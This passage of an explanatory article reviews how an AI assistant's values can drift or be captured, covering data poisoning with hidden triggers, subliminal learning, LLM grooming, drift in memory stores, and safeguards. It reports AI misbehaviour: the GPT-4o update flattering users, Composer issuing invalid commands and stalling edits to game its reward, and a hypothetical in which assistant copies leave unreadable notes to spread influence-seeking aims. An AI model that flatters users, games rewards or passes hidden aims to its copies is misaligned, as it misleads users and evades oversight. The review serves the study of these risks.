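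A campaign group that wants to change how an assistant treats the group's critics has no secret phrase to rely on and is working against what the model has already learned. In that case, the share of false text in the training data seems to matter more. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that in the Qwen experiment mentioned earlier, answers changed more often as that share rose, and more than 55% were false once it reached 90%. Beliefs also tended to flip suddenly between one saved version of a model and the next, so a developer who tested only occasionally might get no early warning.

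General damage to a model also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the text that models trained on and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative worsening Δ roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

C and *a* are constants fitted to the results, and both vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, a tenth of the bad text would do a tenth of the damage, and if *a* were 2, it would do a hundredth. A small group therefore has little chance of making a shared model worse at everything. It is most likely to shift the model on a narrow subject that other people's data don't cover.

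### When clean data makes planted data stronger

Adding clean data can even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a kind of bird and the answer was an American bird name that has gone out of use since the 1830s. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3 8B sounded like a 19th-century writer in only 8.1% of its replies to Michael's questions about other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names that are still current, the figure for Michael rose to 71.9%, while replies to other users rarely changed.

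Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the old-fashioned style, *y*, depends partly on the task of naming birds and partly on whether the user is Michael:

$$y = a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{Michael}$$

In every planted example, the task and the name are present (both equal 1) and the style is old-fashioned (*y* = 1), which implies only that *a* + *b* = 1. According to the researchers, training then tends to put most of the credit on the task, so the style doesn't appear when Michael asks about something else. In the clean examples, the task is present, Michael is absent and *y* is 0, so *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1, and the model learns to associate the style with the name.

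The effect requires a trigger that the clean data lacks and a minimum number of planted examples. With 100 old bird names instead of 600, a second model, Gemma 3 4B, used the old-fashioned style in only 7.7% of its replies to Michael. The clean data also has to resemble the planted data. When the clean data consisted of unrelated instructions, the effect did not appear.

The effect was weaker for bad behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on examples of cheating with instructions that asked for it, a technique meant to stop the cheating from spreading to other situations. Under those same instructions, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time. That rate was 15.7% when four-fifths of the training set was clean examples with ordinary instructions. The rate of misaligned answers did not rise under ordinary instructions.

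A group's name could conceivably act as such a trigger. If members' conversations nearly always mention the group, and other people's similar conversations never do, a shared model might learn to behave differently whenever the name comes up. Most users would see no change, and neither would a developer whose tests left the name out. This is only a possibility, because the traits planted in the experiments were much simpler than a political loyalty.

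### From planted claims to decisions

It is easier to get a model to repeat a claim than to act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 copies or rewordings of false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

The researchers also built a game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards. Its only clues were the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four of the cards. The program used a fixed rule that could correct one wrong answer. Training the model on false statements made the program pick the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the same amount of training on true statements did.

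Conversely, models still got some facts right when asked directly, but the correct answers had lost much of their lead over the false ones, and the program picked the planted card more often for those facts too. Later training on true statements restored the correct direct answers but not the decisions. A developer who tested only a model's statements, or only its choices, could therefore be misled.

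A second experiment used real posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook users wrongly posted that 183 arsonists had been arrested. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on text that included 100 passages based on such posts, less than 2% of the total. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

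The model said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. It often said this without giving the inflated number. The model still learned the story when the researchers used the true figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests. How a campaign group's leaflets describe an event may therefore matter more than the figures in them, and a fact-checker who corrected only the figures would miss much of the effect.

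### Tay, GPT-4o and the Pravda network

People have been trying to influence shared chatbots for at least a decade. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot. CNN (2016) described it as "essentially one central program" that picked up language from everyone who talked to it. Tay was soon praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, blaming a coordinated attack. Many of its worst posts were echoes, because users had found that Tay would repeat anything if they told it to. Others were not, and Microsoft never made clear how much the program had learned. Tay is therefore weaker evidence than often claimed that a few trolls can corrupt a learning system.

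The flattering version of GPT-4o is better evidence that ratings can change a shared model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this reward and other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

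No group had coordinated those ratings. Many users each slightly preferred agreeable answers, and training added the preferences together. Dilution kept any individual from having much influence, as it should, but the result was still bad. A small group with an unusual aim couldn't expect other users' ratings to reinforce its own. They might do so somewhat if the group's aim matched what other users already preferred, for example if its members rewarded the assistant for praising them.

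The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, and the measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The Pravda network tries to influence chatbots through text rather than ratings. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a France 24 report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant more for chatbots than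 for people, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

The two best-known audits of the effect had conflicting results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, running the tests from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) cites these figures as showing little support for the grooming theory.

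Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when there is a data void, meaning reliable sources have published little on the subject. That could explain much of the disagreement, because a data void is more likely for an obscure false story than for a well-covered one. Both audits were small, and the choice of questions could easily have produced the difference.

Mass publishing can still do harm through data voids. Lawfare describes how a story can saturate fringe outlets until systems that summarise the web repeat it, and a publisher with millions of articles can fill many voids. But relying on voids limits what the publisher can achieve, much as the campaign group is limited to matters that other users' ratings don't cover. The audits can't show whether the claims had entered any model's weights. Chatbots that search the web could have found the articles when answering,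 in which case the influence would disappear once the search engine dropped the sites.

### A model retrained every five hours

By the time OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it had released five major updates to that model in about a year. Composer, a model that writes code inside the popular programming tool Cursor, now learns from its users much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Composer's developers can release a new version as often as every five hours. They collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the model's weights, run a set of tests, and release the new version if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

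The developers compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. These modest gains came from the reactions of people doing real work.

The model also learned behaviors its developers didn't want. At first, they discarded every example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a change to the reward, it would have edited less and less. The developers noticed this through monitoring and corrected it.

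Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work, because they complain when it's bad. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but much less so for a slanted briefing, because a reader who shares the slant has no reason to complain.

Composer's developers don't report whether a small group of users could steer it. They say the signal is noisy and needs large batches of data, so other users' reactions would probably dilute a small group's influence somewhat. But they are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. An organisation with its own version would supply all of the reactions, so its influence would not be diluted.

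### Spread from one copy to another

A small group might not need to influence the shared training data if one changed copy of an assistant could change the others. The change could spread, for example, through a memory store that all the campaign group's branches used. Cheating spread between agents in a similar way in Vaid's networks, through files that recorded what other agents had done.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that some values would spread between copies of an AI assistant more easily than others. Suppose a few copies pick up unusual aims by chance. A copy with a long-term aim might leave notes encouraging later copies to adopt it, because copies that share the aim will help to achieve it. A copy that cares only about its current task has no reason to do this. In the post's example, a copy that dislikes how its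 developer treats AI systems writes a note, in a form that people can't read, to make future copies care more about the issue. Among the aims that arise by chance, those that involve gaining influence should therefore become more common.

A small advantage would be enough, given time. Let *s* be the extra rate at which copies with such an aim pass it on in each round of shared memory. The odds that a copy has the aim then grow as follows:

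$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \text{starting odds} \times (1 + s)^n$$

If one copy in 1,000 starts with the aim and *s* is 0.1, half the copies have it after about 73 rounds. If people find and delete such notes often enough to make *s* negative, the aim dies out. The argument gives a reason to expect *s* to be positive before anyone intervenes, but nobody has measured *s*.

Influence-seeking aims would also compete with habits that can spread because users like them, without any copy intending to spread them. Flattery might be one such habit. The developer and the users decide which copies and notes are kept, so an aim that annoyed them would be at a disadvantage unless the copies hid it. Whether influence-seeking aims or popular habits spread more probably depends on how closely anyone reads the shared notes.

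Values could also pass between copies through training. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible there. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Another copy trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from an ordinary copy to the training data, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time, although no list contained a German word.

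Subliminal learning requires the two models to start from the same weights, as copies of one assistant do. A developer who trained a new version on the output of copies that a curated source had changed might not detect the problem by reading that output. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose a simple trait and explicitly instructed the first copy to show it every time. A slant that a group's assistant had acquired gradually would be a much weaker signal.

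Redwood Research also points out that not all repeated training works as a shared memory. When a developer trains on human ratings, people decide which behaviour to reinforce, so a copy can't easily pass a specific idea to its successors. It would have to behave in a way that earned good ratings, and perhaps coordinate with other copies. Redwood Research calls the whole risk speculative, because no clear example has appeared yet and it isn't known whether such values would spread through notes, shared documents or training.

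## How can captured values be told from ordinary adaptation?

Suppose the campaign group's assistant tells a visitor in January that the treasurer who resigned in protest deserved a fair hearing, but says the opposite in December. Its values may have changed, or only its answer. Even a real change in values need not be bad, since anyone who works for an organisation for a year picks up some of its outlook. The group has captured the assistant's values only if they really changed, the group's material caused the change, and there is something wrong with the change.

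### Four explanations for one changed answer

The assistant may be flattering a visitor it takes for a party member, playing a loyal party worker as it would in a story, or matching the tone and views of the leaflets in its context. Or it may have adopted the new view as its own, in which case it would still hold that view after all three influences were removed.

Psychologists draw a similar line for people who conform to a group. As *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) explains, some people go along because they want the group to accept them, mostly when others are watching. Others treat the group's judgement as evidence, and they may come to agree in private too. A model has no private life to observe, but a developer can test it in four situations where the explanations predict different things:

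- **Fresh session:** a stranger asks the question in a new chat, with no leaflets in the context.
- **Unrelated task:** the job never mentions the group or its causes.
- **Costly choice:** acting on the new value means giving up something else the model was trained to do, such as satisfying the user.
- **Cross-examination:** an interviewer challenges the new view over several turns.

| Explanation | Fresh session | Unrelated task | Costly choice | Cross-examination |
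|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Old answer returns, or shifts towards the stranger's view | No effect unless the user's wishes show | Sides with whoever is asking | Gives way to the interviewer |
| Role-play | Old answer returns unless something sets up the part again | Effect only where the part seems to apply | Drops the part if the stakes look real | Steps out of the part when asked sincerely |
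| Following the document | Old answer returns | Effect only while the leaflets are in the context | Does what the leaflets recommend | Drops the view once the interviewer discredits the leaflets |
| Conversion | New answer stays | New value shows | Keeps to the new value at some cost | Defends the view as its own |

If the assistant has a memory store, the developer should run the fresh session both with and without the stored notes. A new answer that appears only with the notes is shallow drift.

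Flattery, role-play and conversion are hard to tell apart within a single conversation. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Qwen3-14B discussed a trade-off between self-direction and security with a simulated user. Its first reply strongly favoured one value, and its later replies became milder, shifting in the direction the user was pushing. All three explanations would produce this pattern. Vaid's experiments on cheating did include a fresh start, and the influence mostly disappeared. That looks more like compliance than conversion.

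Role-play may also fade by itself. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) found that models gradually lost their assigned roles in long dialogues, until their replies resembled those of a model without one. If a view weakens while a member is still encouraging it, the assistant is therefore more likely to be playing a role than expressing a conviction. But the group could renew the role every morning through the assistant's standing instructions.

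Another possible explanation is that the assistant never had a firm view of the treasurer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) had models choose among four answers, then suggested a fifth and counted how often they switched. It links switching to how uncertain the model was beforehand, which suggests that some apparent flattery reflects uncertainty instead.

The assistant may instead be echoing repeated text. Experiments on peer pressure usually show a model several speakers who all give the same wrong answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removed the speakers and left only the repeated answer, and most of the effect remained. The models' explanations of their new answers rarely mentioned the text that had influenced them, so asking the assistant why it changed its mind about the treasurer would be a poor test.

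### What a questionnaire can and can't show

The cheapest check would be to give the assistant a survey of values in January and again in December. But a model's scores can shift when someone merely reorders the questions, so the developer first needs to know how much they vary when nothing has happened:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average change in score after the group's material}}{\text{average change in score after nothing}}$$

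*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) compared changes in personality questionnaire scores with and without a life event, using 100 simulated characters and 11 events. Across eight models, scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points when nothing happened, and by 0.100 to 0.237 points after an event that the character had reflected on. The ratio of movement after an event to movement without one ranged from 1.6 to 9.0. At 1.6, repeating the questionnaire alone produced more than half as much movement as the event did. A high ratio rules out noise but not role-play, which is what these models were doing.

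A consistent score can still be a poor guide to behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test in which each model rated itself 30 times on each of 300 statements about habits that matter in AI models, such as agreeing too readily or refusing too often. The models' ratings were consistent, but only those for wordiness matched their behaviour.

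*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which tested 11 models on four tasks, is more encouraging about some questions. Within one conversation, questions about a specific intended behaviour predicted what the models did about as well as they predict what people do, while questions about broad personality traits did not. Across separate conversations, the match held only for behaviour with roots outside the immediate prompt, such as biases from training, and it collapsed for flattery. A survey might therefore detect a slant that nightly training had put into the assistant's weights, but it would reveal little about how the assistant behaves when a member wants agreement.

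Role-play can also change a model's survey answers without changing its behavior much. *The Personality Illusion* reports that giving models a persona moved their self-descriptions in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on their behavior. Geng's team, however, found cases where a model's choices moved more than its statements.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measures the gap between a model's stated values and its choices. It scores the model on ten basic values twice, once from a questionnaire and once from the actions it picks in everyday scenarios, then correlates the two sets of scores. Giving an assistant both tests in January and again in December would show whether its statements and choices had moved together.

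The result can also depend on who or what judges the behaviour. Atif and colleagues asked two people from different cultural backgrounds to rate 40 conversations from their simulation, and compared their ratings with those of two AI models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the people's agreement was 0.41 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.10 with GPT-5.2. The researchers kept Gemini as their main judge, although 0.41 is not high either.

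Adding more AI judges may not help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) used four that largely agreed with one another, but warns that this doesn't show people would agree with them. It also measured change from each model's behaviour early in the conversation, so bad early behaviour could become the standard. For the group's assistant, the baseline should be the version its developer released, because the leaflets may already have influenced the assistant by the end of the first month.

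Judges are less important when a test produces a result that can be checked directly. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives an agent a character with a particular trait, then an everyday errand that never mentions the trait but should bring it out in what the agent does. Fixed rules check about four-fifths of the outcomes, and an AI judge handles only free-text dialogue. A developer could similarly ask the group's assistant to write up the minutes of a residents' meeting at which one person objected to everything, then check whether the December version left out objections that the released version included. That comparison wouldn't require a judge to interpret tone.

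### How deeply a model holds what it has learned

The closest thing to a full test of conversion concerns facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, from plausible recent events to a law of gravity that contradicts basic physics. They compared three methods. The first put the claim in the model's standing instructions, using the most effective of 20 versions that a Claude model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second edited selected weights directly, and mostly failed. The third fine-tuned the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

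In the campaign group example, the first method is like keeping leaflets in the assistant's context. The third is like training the assistant on them overnight, but it uses far more text.

The researchers then measured what they call belief depth. They checked whether the model used the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. For example, a model taught to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it is treating a statement as true.

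| Test | Claim in the instructions | Claim trained in through documents |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses it in indirectly related tasks | Mostly | Mostly |
| Model keeps it under direct challenge | Often not | Mostly, but less often for absurd claims |
| Ordinary probe classes it as true | Mostly | Mostly |
| Stricter probe can't tell it from real knowledge | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

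The first row weakens one of the four tests. A model with the claim in its instructions applied it to problems several steps removed from it, then often gave it up when challenged. So if the leaflets are still in the context, seeing the new value in an unrelated task isn't enough to show conversion. Cross-examination distinguished the two methods much better.

Slocum and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-32B, reason at greater length, up to about 1,200 tokens, about whether its knowledge was reliable. This made almost no difference to its belief in the claims it had been trained on. An assistant that has absorbed a slant in training probably won't notice it just because someone asks it to reflect.

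Some of these beliefs varied with the task. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The stricter probe is also hard to interpret because it may detect quirks of the invented documents rather than disbelief.

The researchers tested isolated facts and say that beliefs about what is right remain to be studied. Cross-examination would be harder to interpret for values, because there may be good arguments for both loyalty and fairness, whereas the evidence contradicts a false claim about cakes. If the assistant gave up its loyalty to the group after four turns, it might have held that value sincerely and then heard a better argument. A fair test would challenge the released version's commitment to fairness just as hard. If the released version gave up that commitment equally quickly,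 the test would show only that the model is easy to persuade.

### The case for an assistant that shares its user's values

If the assistant passes all these tests, its values have changed. Whether that is wrong depends partly on what assistants are for. Value drift is defined as a change the developer did not intend, but some people think developers should intend for an assistant's values to change in this way.

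Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes an assistant that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences. It would train on that person's emails, chats and past sessions, keep updating its weights as the person worked, and ask them questions whenever it was unsure. Branwen argues that today's chatbots serve the companies that own them, which profit from advertising, subscriptions and eventually replacing the user. Chatbots also tend to obey any text in their context. An assistant trained to act for one particular person would treat a stranger's instruction to send out passwords as most people treat a phishing email.

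One of the proposal's principles, which Branwen calls "mental sovereignty", is that no company's rules should steer people through their own assistants, even if those rules are well meant. Slow value drift would be tolerable, because the assistant only has to stay close to its user for a lifetime and can keep asking what the user wants.

Much of this is untested. Branwen has founded a startup to build such assistants, but was still exploring a first prototype in summer 2026 and describes the resistance to attacks as speculation. The proposal also works best with one user. A member's own guardian angel might protect that member from the group, since it would read the leaflets without obeying them. A group's shared assistant would have to follow somebody's values when members disagreed. Branwen suggests that organisations could have assistants modelled on several people, but that doesn't determine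 what such an assistant owes a member who wants to leave.

Gârbacea (2026) makes a more moderate case in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Developers usually combine many people's ratings into a single standard. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the model learns to be direct, which makes it a worse assistant for the minority. Someone in the minority on several such questions is served worse on all of them. Gârbacea argues that no way of combining preferences is neutral, so an assistant for everyone already has particular people's values, mostly those of educated Western English speakers.

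Gârbacea would still limit what users can change. An assistant could freely adapt its tone, format and level of detail, because these mainly affect the user. On value-laden topics it would need safeguards, such as letting users see, correct and reset what it has learned about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of third parties would stay the same for everyone.

### The case for values that no single user can rewrite

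The strongest reason for such limits is that an assistant's answers affect people who had no part in shaping it. Newcomers who ask the group's assistant for a balanced reading list never agreed to its biases, and neither did the critics it might leave out. Shared standards also make it easier to hold developers to account, because an auditor can thoroughly test one model but not millions of personal versions with different standards of fairness. Developers can keep a few commitments the same for everyone, as Anthropic does with the firm rules in Claude's constitution, and let the rest vary.

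Fixed values have drawbacks too, because a developer can be wrong and a model that resists bad influence may also resist correction. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes this trade-off in tests of 23 models. Methods that help a model resist mistaken peers also make it less receptive to correct ones. In the study, how much a model yielded to its peers depended more on what it could verify for itself than on its size. An assistant cannot check whether loyalty matters more than open debate the way it can check a sum.

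Users can also be wrong about their own values. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers an AI adviser that helps people live up to their own ideals. Suppose a vegetarian who keeps lapsing tells the adviser that eating meat no longer seems wrong. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may be making excuses. Accepting every such statement would indulge excuses, but the adviser would hold people to values they no longer have if it accepted none.

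Lang proposes that the two reason through the change together. The adviser should ask what changed, point out inconsistencies, and demand more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler rule to audit assistants: an assistant may drop a user's established preference only if the dialogue clearly shows a lasting change.

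Such rules could also govern changes in the assistant's own values, but Lang's rule has a gap. It requires little justification for small changes, so a patient group could change the values through a series of small edits, as with the file an assistant keeps about itself. To catch this, whoever oversees the assistant would need to compare each new version with the released one.

Lang also warns of "value hijacking", in which the adviser takes over the user's values. This is the reverse of a group capturing an assistant, but the two could reinforce each other. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 people, found that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. If the group's assistant made its members more loyal, they would reward the assistant for greater loyalty, and the members and the assistant could each cite the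 other as evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Four criteria, applied to the campaign group

One possible criterion is whether the people affected know about the change and agree to it, but deciding who is affected is difficult. The group's leaders may be delighted with a loyal assistant, while a member who wants to resign is harmed by its loyalty and may not know that it favors the group. Agreement also counts for less if the assistant helped to produce it, so it is best to ask people before they have spent months with the changed version.

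Another test is whether the change survives exposure to opposing sources. A value that is abandoned at the first good counterargument probably depended on isolation. But surviving doesn't show that a value is sound, since Father Simon's loyalty to his captors also survived. With a model, developers can run a better test by giving a copy of the released version both sides from the beginning. If that copy reaches the same view, one-sided reading probably didn't cause the change.

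Reversibility is a better guide to how serious a mistake would be than to whether a change is a mistake. A change to shared weights is much harder to undo than a nightly adapter, so it needs stronger justification on the other criteria.

The last criterion is harm to others. A briefing labelled neutral that omits the official housing statistics misleads anyone who relies on it, whereas one-sidedness in a speech does little harm because audiences expect it. The table applies every criterion except reversibility to changes the group's assistant might show after a year. The middle column is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment.

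| Change in the assistant | Do those affected know and agree? | Would a copy that read both sides change too? | Does it harm others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group's slogans with members | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Gives more weight to tenants' hardship | Members do, outsiders may not | Possibly | Not in itself |
| Leaves official statistics out of neutral briefings | No | Probably not | Yes, it misleads readers |
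| Stalls when a member asks for help resigning | No | Probably not | Yes, it works against the member |

No single criterion is enough. The slogans, for example, come entirely from one-sided reading, but they are ordinary adaptation because everyone can hear them and they hurt nobody. The last two changes are capture if they persist in a fresh session and nobody ordered them. If an administrator had ordered them, the assistant would be obeying a bad instruction, which is also wrong but has a different remedy.

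The concern for tenants is the hardest to classify. It may be a real change of values that the developer never intended, and reasonable people could welcome it. Much depends on how the assistant treats people who don't share that concern. If it gives a landlord a fair summary of the case against rent control when asked, it has taken on a cause but is still fair to those who disagree.

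## What keeps a model's values in place, and how well does it work?

An assistant that comes to care more about tenants may not need correcting, but one that stalls over resignation letters does. The developer could intervene during the conversation, in the memory store, when the weights change, or in the training that first gave the assistant its values. Each safeguard covers only some of the ways the campaign group could influence the assistant. A developer can enforce a safeguard on its own servers, but a group that runs an open model can switch it off.

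### During a conversation

The easiest safeguard to add is a goal reminder, a message that restates what the model is supposed to do. When Dongre and colleagues inserted two reminders into each simulated customer conversation, most models immediately moved back towards the goal. An AI judge's ratings of how well their replies fitted the goal rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. In some cases, though, the models drifted again in later turns.

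In the campaign group's office, such reminders would repeat the administrator's goals. The developer would have to add its own reminders, for example that critics deserve a fair summary.

Reminders also seem to do little once training has changed the weights. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking one of them. The model then gave far more harmful answers than before the rewards, even when its instructions included the rules or its reasoning began with a reminder of them.

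Activation capping works inside the model instead. Lu and colleagues had found that models gave more harmful answers when their activations moved away from the ordinary assistant's end of the Assistant Axis. Capping sets a floor on that movement:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the model, *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the floor. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v*, which moves the position back to 5 and changes nothing else about the activations.

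Lu and colleagues chose the floor by measuring 912,000 responses, some from the ordinary assistant and some from the model playing other characters. The best results came from setting it at the 25th percentile of those responses, roughly the assistant's average position. They applied it at eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to draw them out. The models did no worse on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the setting that did best on these same tests, so the effect might be smaller on new prompts.

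They also replayed the conversation in which Qwen had called a user a pioneer for believing it was conscious. With capping, the model hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The replay reused the original user messages, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the more reserved replies.

Capping should work whether the push comes from the context or from the memory store, because both act through the activations. But a floor measured on the original model may not suit one whose weights have changed. None of the four ability tests involved writing fiction, where a model may need to drop the assistant's manner. For the campaign group's assistant, the main problem is that the floor limits only one kind of movement. A model well above the floor could still write a calm, businesslike briefing that leaves out the official housing statistics.

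### In the memory store

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a monitoring program can read an assistant's stored notes alongside its actions and written reasoning. But the notes don't show how the model uses them, and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it does. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working more on methods that inspect activations directly. For a memory store, a simpler check is to run the same task with and without a note and compare the results, as the experiments on tool-drift did.

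Each note could also carry a record of who said it, in which session, and which older notes the assistant had in its context at the time. Such a record would have helped in the audiobook case, where a memory program saved the assistant's own suggestion as the user's wish. It would also make deletion more effective, because a member who deleted Monday's note about the group's housing figures would see that Thursday's summary depended on it, and could delete or rewrite that too. However, some good notes would be deleted along with the bad ones.

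Labels can also make a model reject too many claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rejected true claims as well as false ones when given a note that several reports shared a source.

A developer could also make the assistant read other sources on a schedule. The reading would probably have to continue indefinitely, because the Fox News viewers seemed to return to their old views once they stopped watching CNN. It should probably also start early, because warnings about a cheat worked far better on agents before their group had approved it. But someone has to choose the other sources, and that selection is itself a curated source. There seems to be no published test of whether scheduled reading keeps an assistant's values steady over months.

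### When the weights change

A developer has fewer places to intervene once learning changes the model's weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that nothing in the weights separates a model's safety training from its other abilities.

One remedy is to penalise distance from the released model. Training then looks for weights θ that balance the error L on the new material against the distance *d* from the released weights θ₀:

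$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to minimise } \; L(\theta) + \lambda \, d(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The number λ sets the strength of the anchor. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0, while a weight of 1 would fit the new material best. If the error is the squared distance from 1 and the anchor's penalty is λ times the squared distance from 0, minimizing their sum moves the weight to 1/(1 + λ). The weight moves halfway to 1 when λ is 1 and a quarter of the way when λ is 3.

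The penalty applies whether the assistant learns a slant or a useful lesson. It can also miss a small change that matters, since an assistant could become unfair to one former treasurer while hardly changing in any other way.

θ₀ also has to remain the released version. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares training cycles that each start from the original model with cycles that carry the changed weights forward. As the title says, repeating the training mostly adds little. But after the first cycle, these models learned from answers that the previous version had written, whereas the campaign group would keep supplying fresh leaflets.

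Another remedy is replay, which mixes earlier training data in with the new. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested it on Llama-style models trained on 100 billion tokens of text in each of several languages. Replay made learning more stable and prevented forgetting at every model size. So did gradient alignment, which favours weight changes that help with both old and new material.

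That study measured knowledge. The closest evidence on values comes from the economics experiment, where mixing in ordinary assistant conversations weakened the political shift. Replay takes extra computing, and it protects only what the replayed data contain. A developer who wanted to preserve fairness to critics would need to include examples of it.

### Tests and rollback

Jackson and colleagues test each new version of Composer before release. A new version every five hours could add up to about 1,750 in a year.

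Suppose such a developer had a fairness test that raised an alarm when a new version scored a point below the last one. If each version lost a hundredth of a point, the model would lose about 17 points in a year without setting off the alarm. Comparing each version with the original would catch the change after 100 updates, or about three weeks, but only if the test covered the right subject. Thorough testing also takes time. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may keep their most freely learning agents mostly in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can test them. Users would then wait longer to benefit from new lessons.

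If the model fails a test, the developer can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o. Rollback undoes every change to the weights since that version, including useful ones. But it doesn't remove what the changed model has already written into memory stores or the training data for its successor.

The forum post also presents continual learning as an opportunity. A developer who noticed an assistant treating critics unfairly could quickly retrain it on that situation, which might work better than adding a line to its instructions. The post leaves open whether methods that teach a model skills well will correct its values equally well.

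### Values that carry over to new situations

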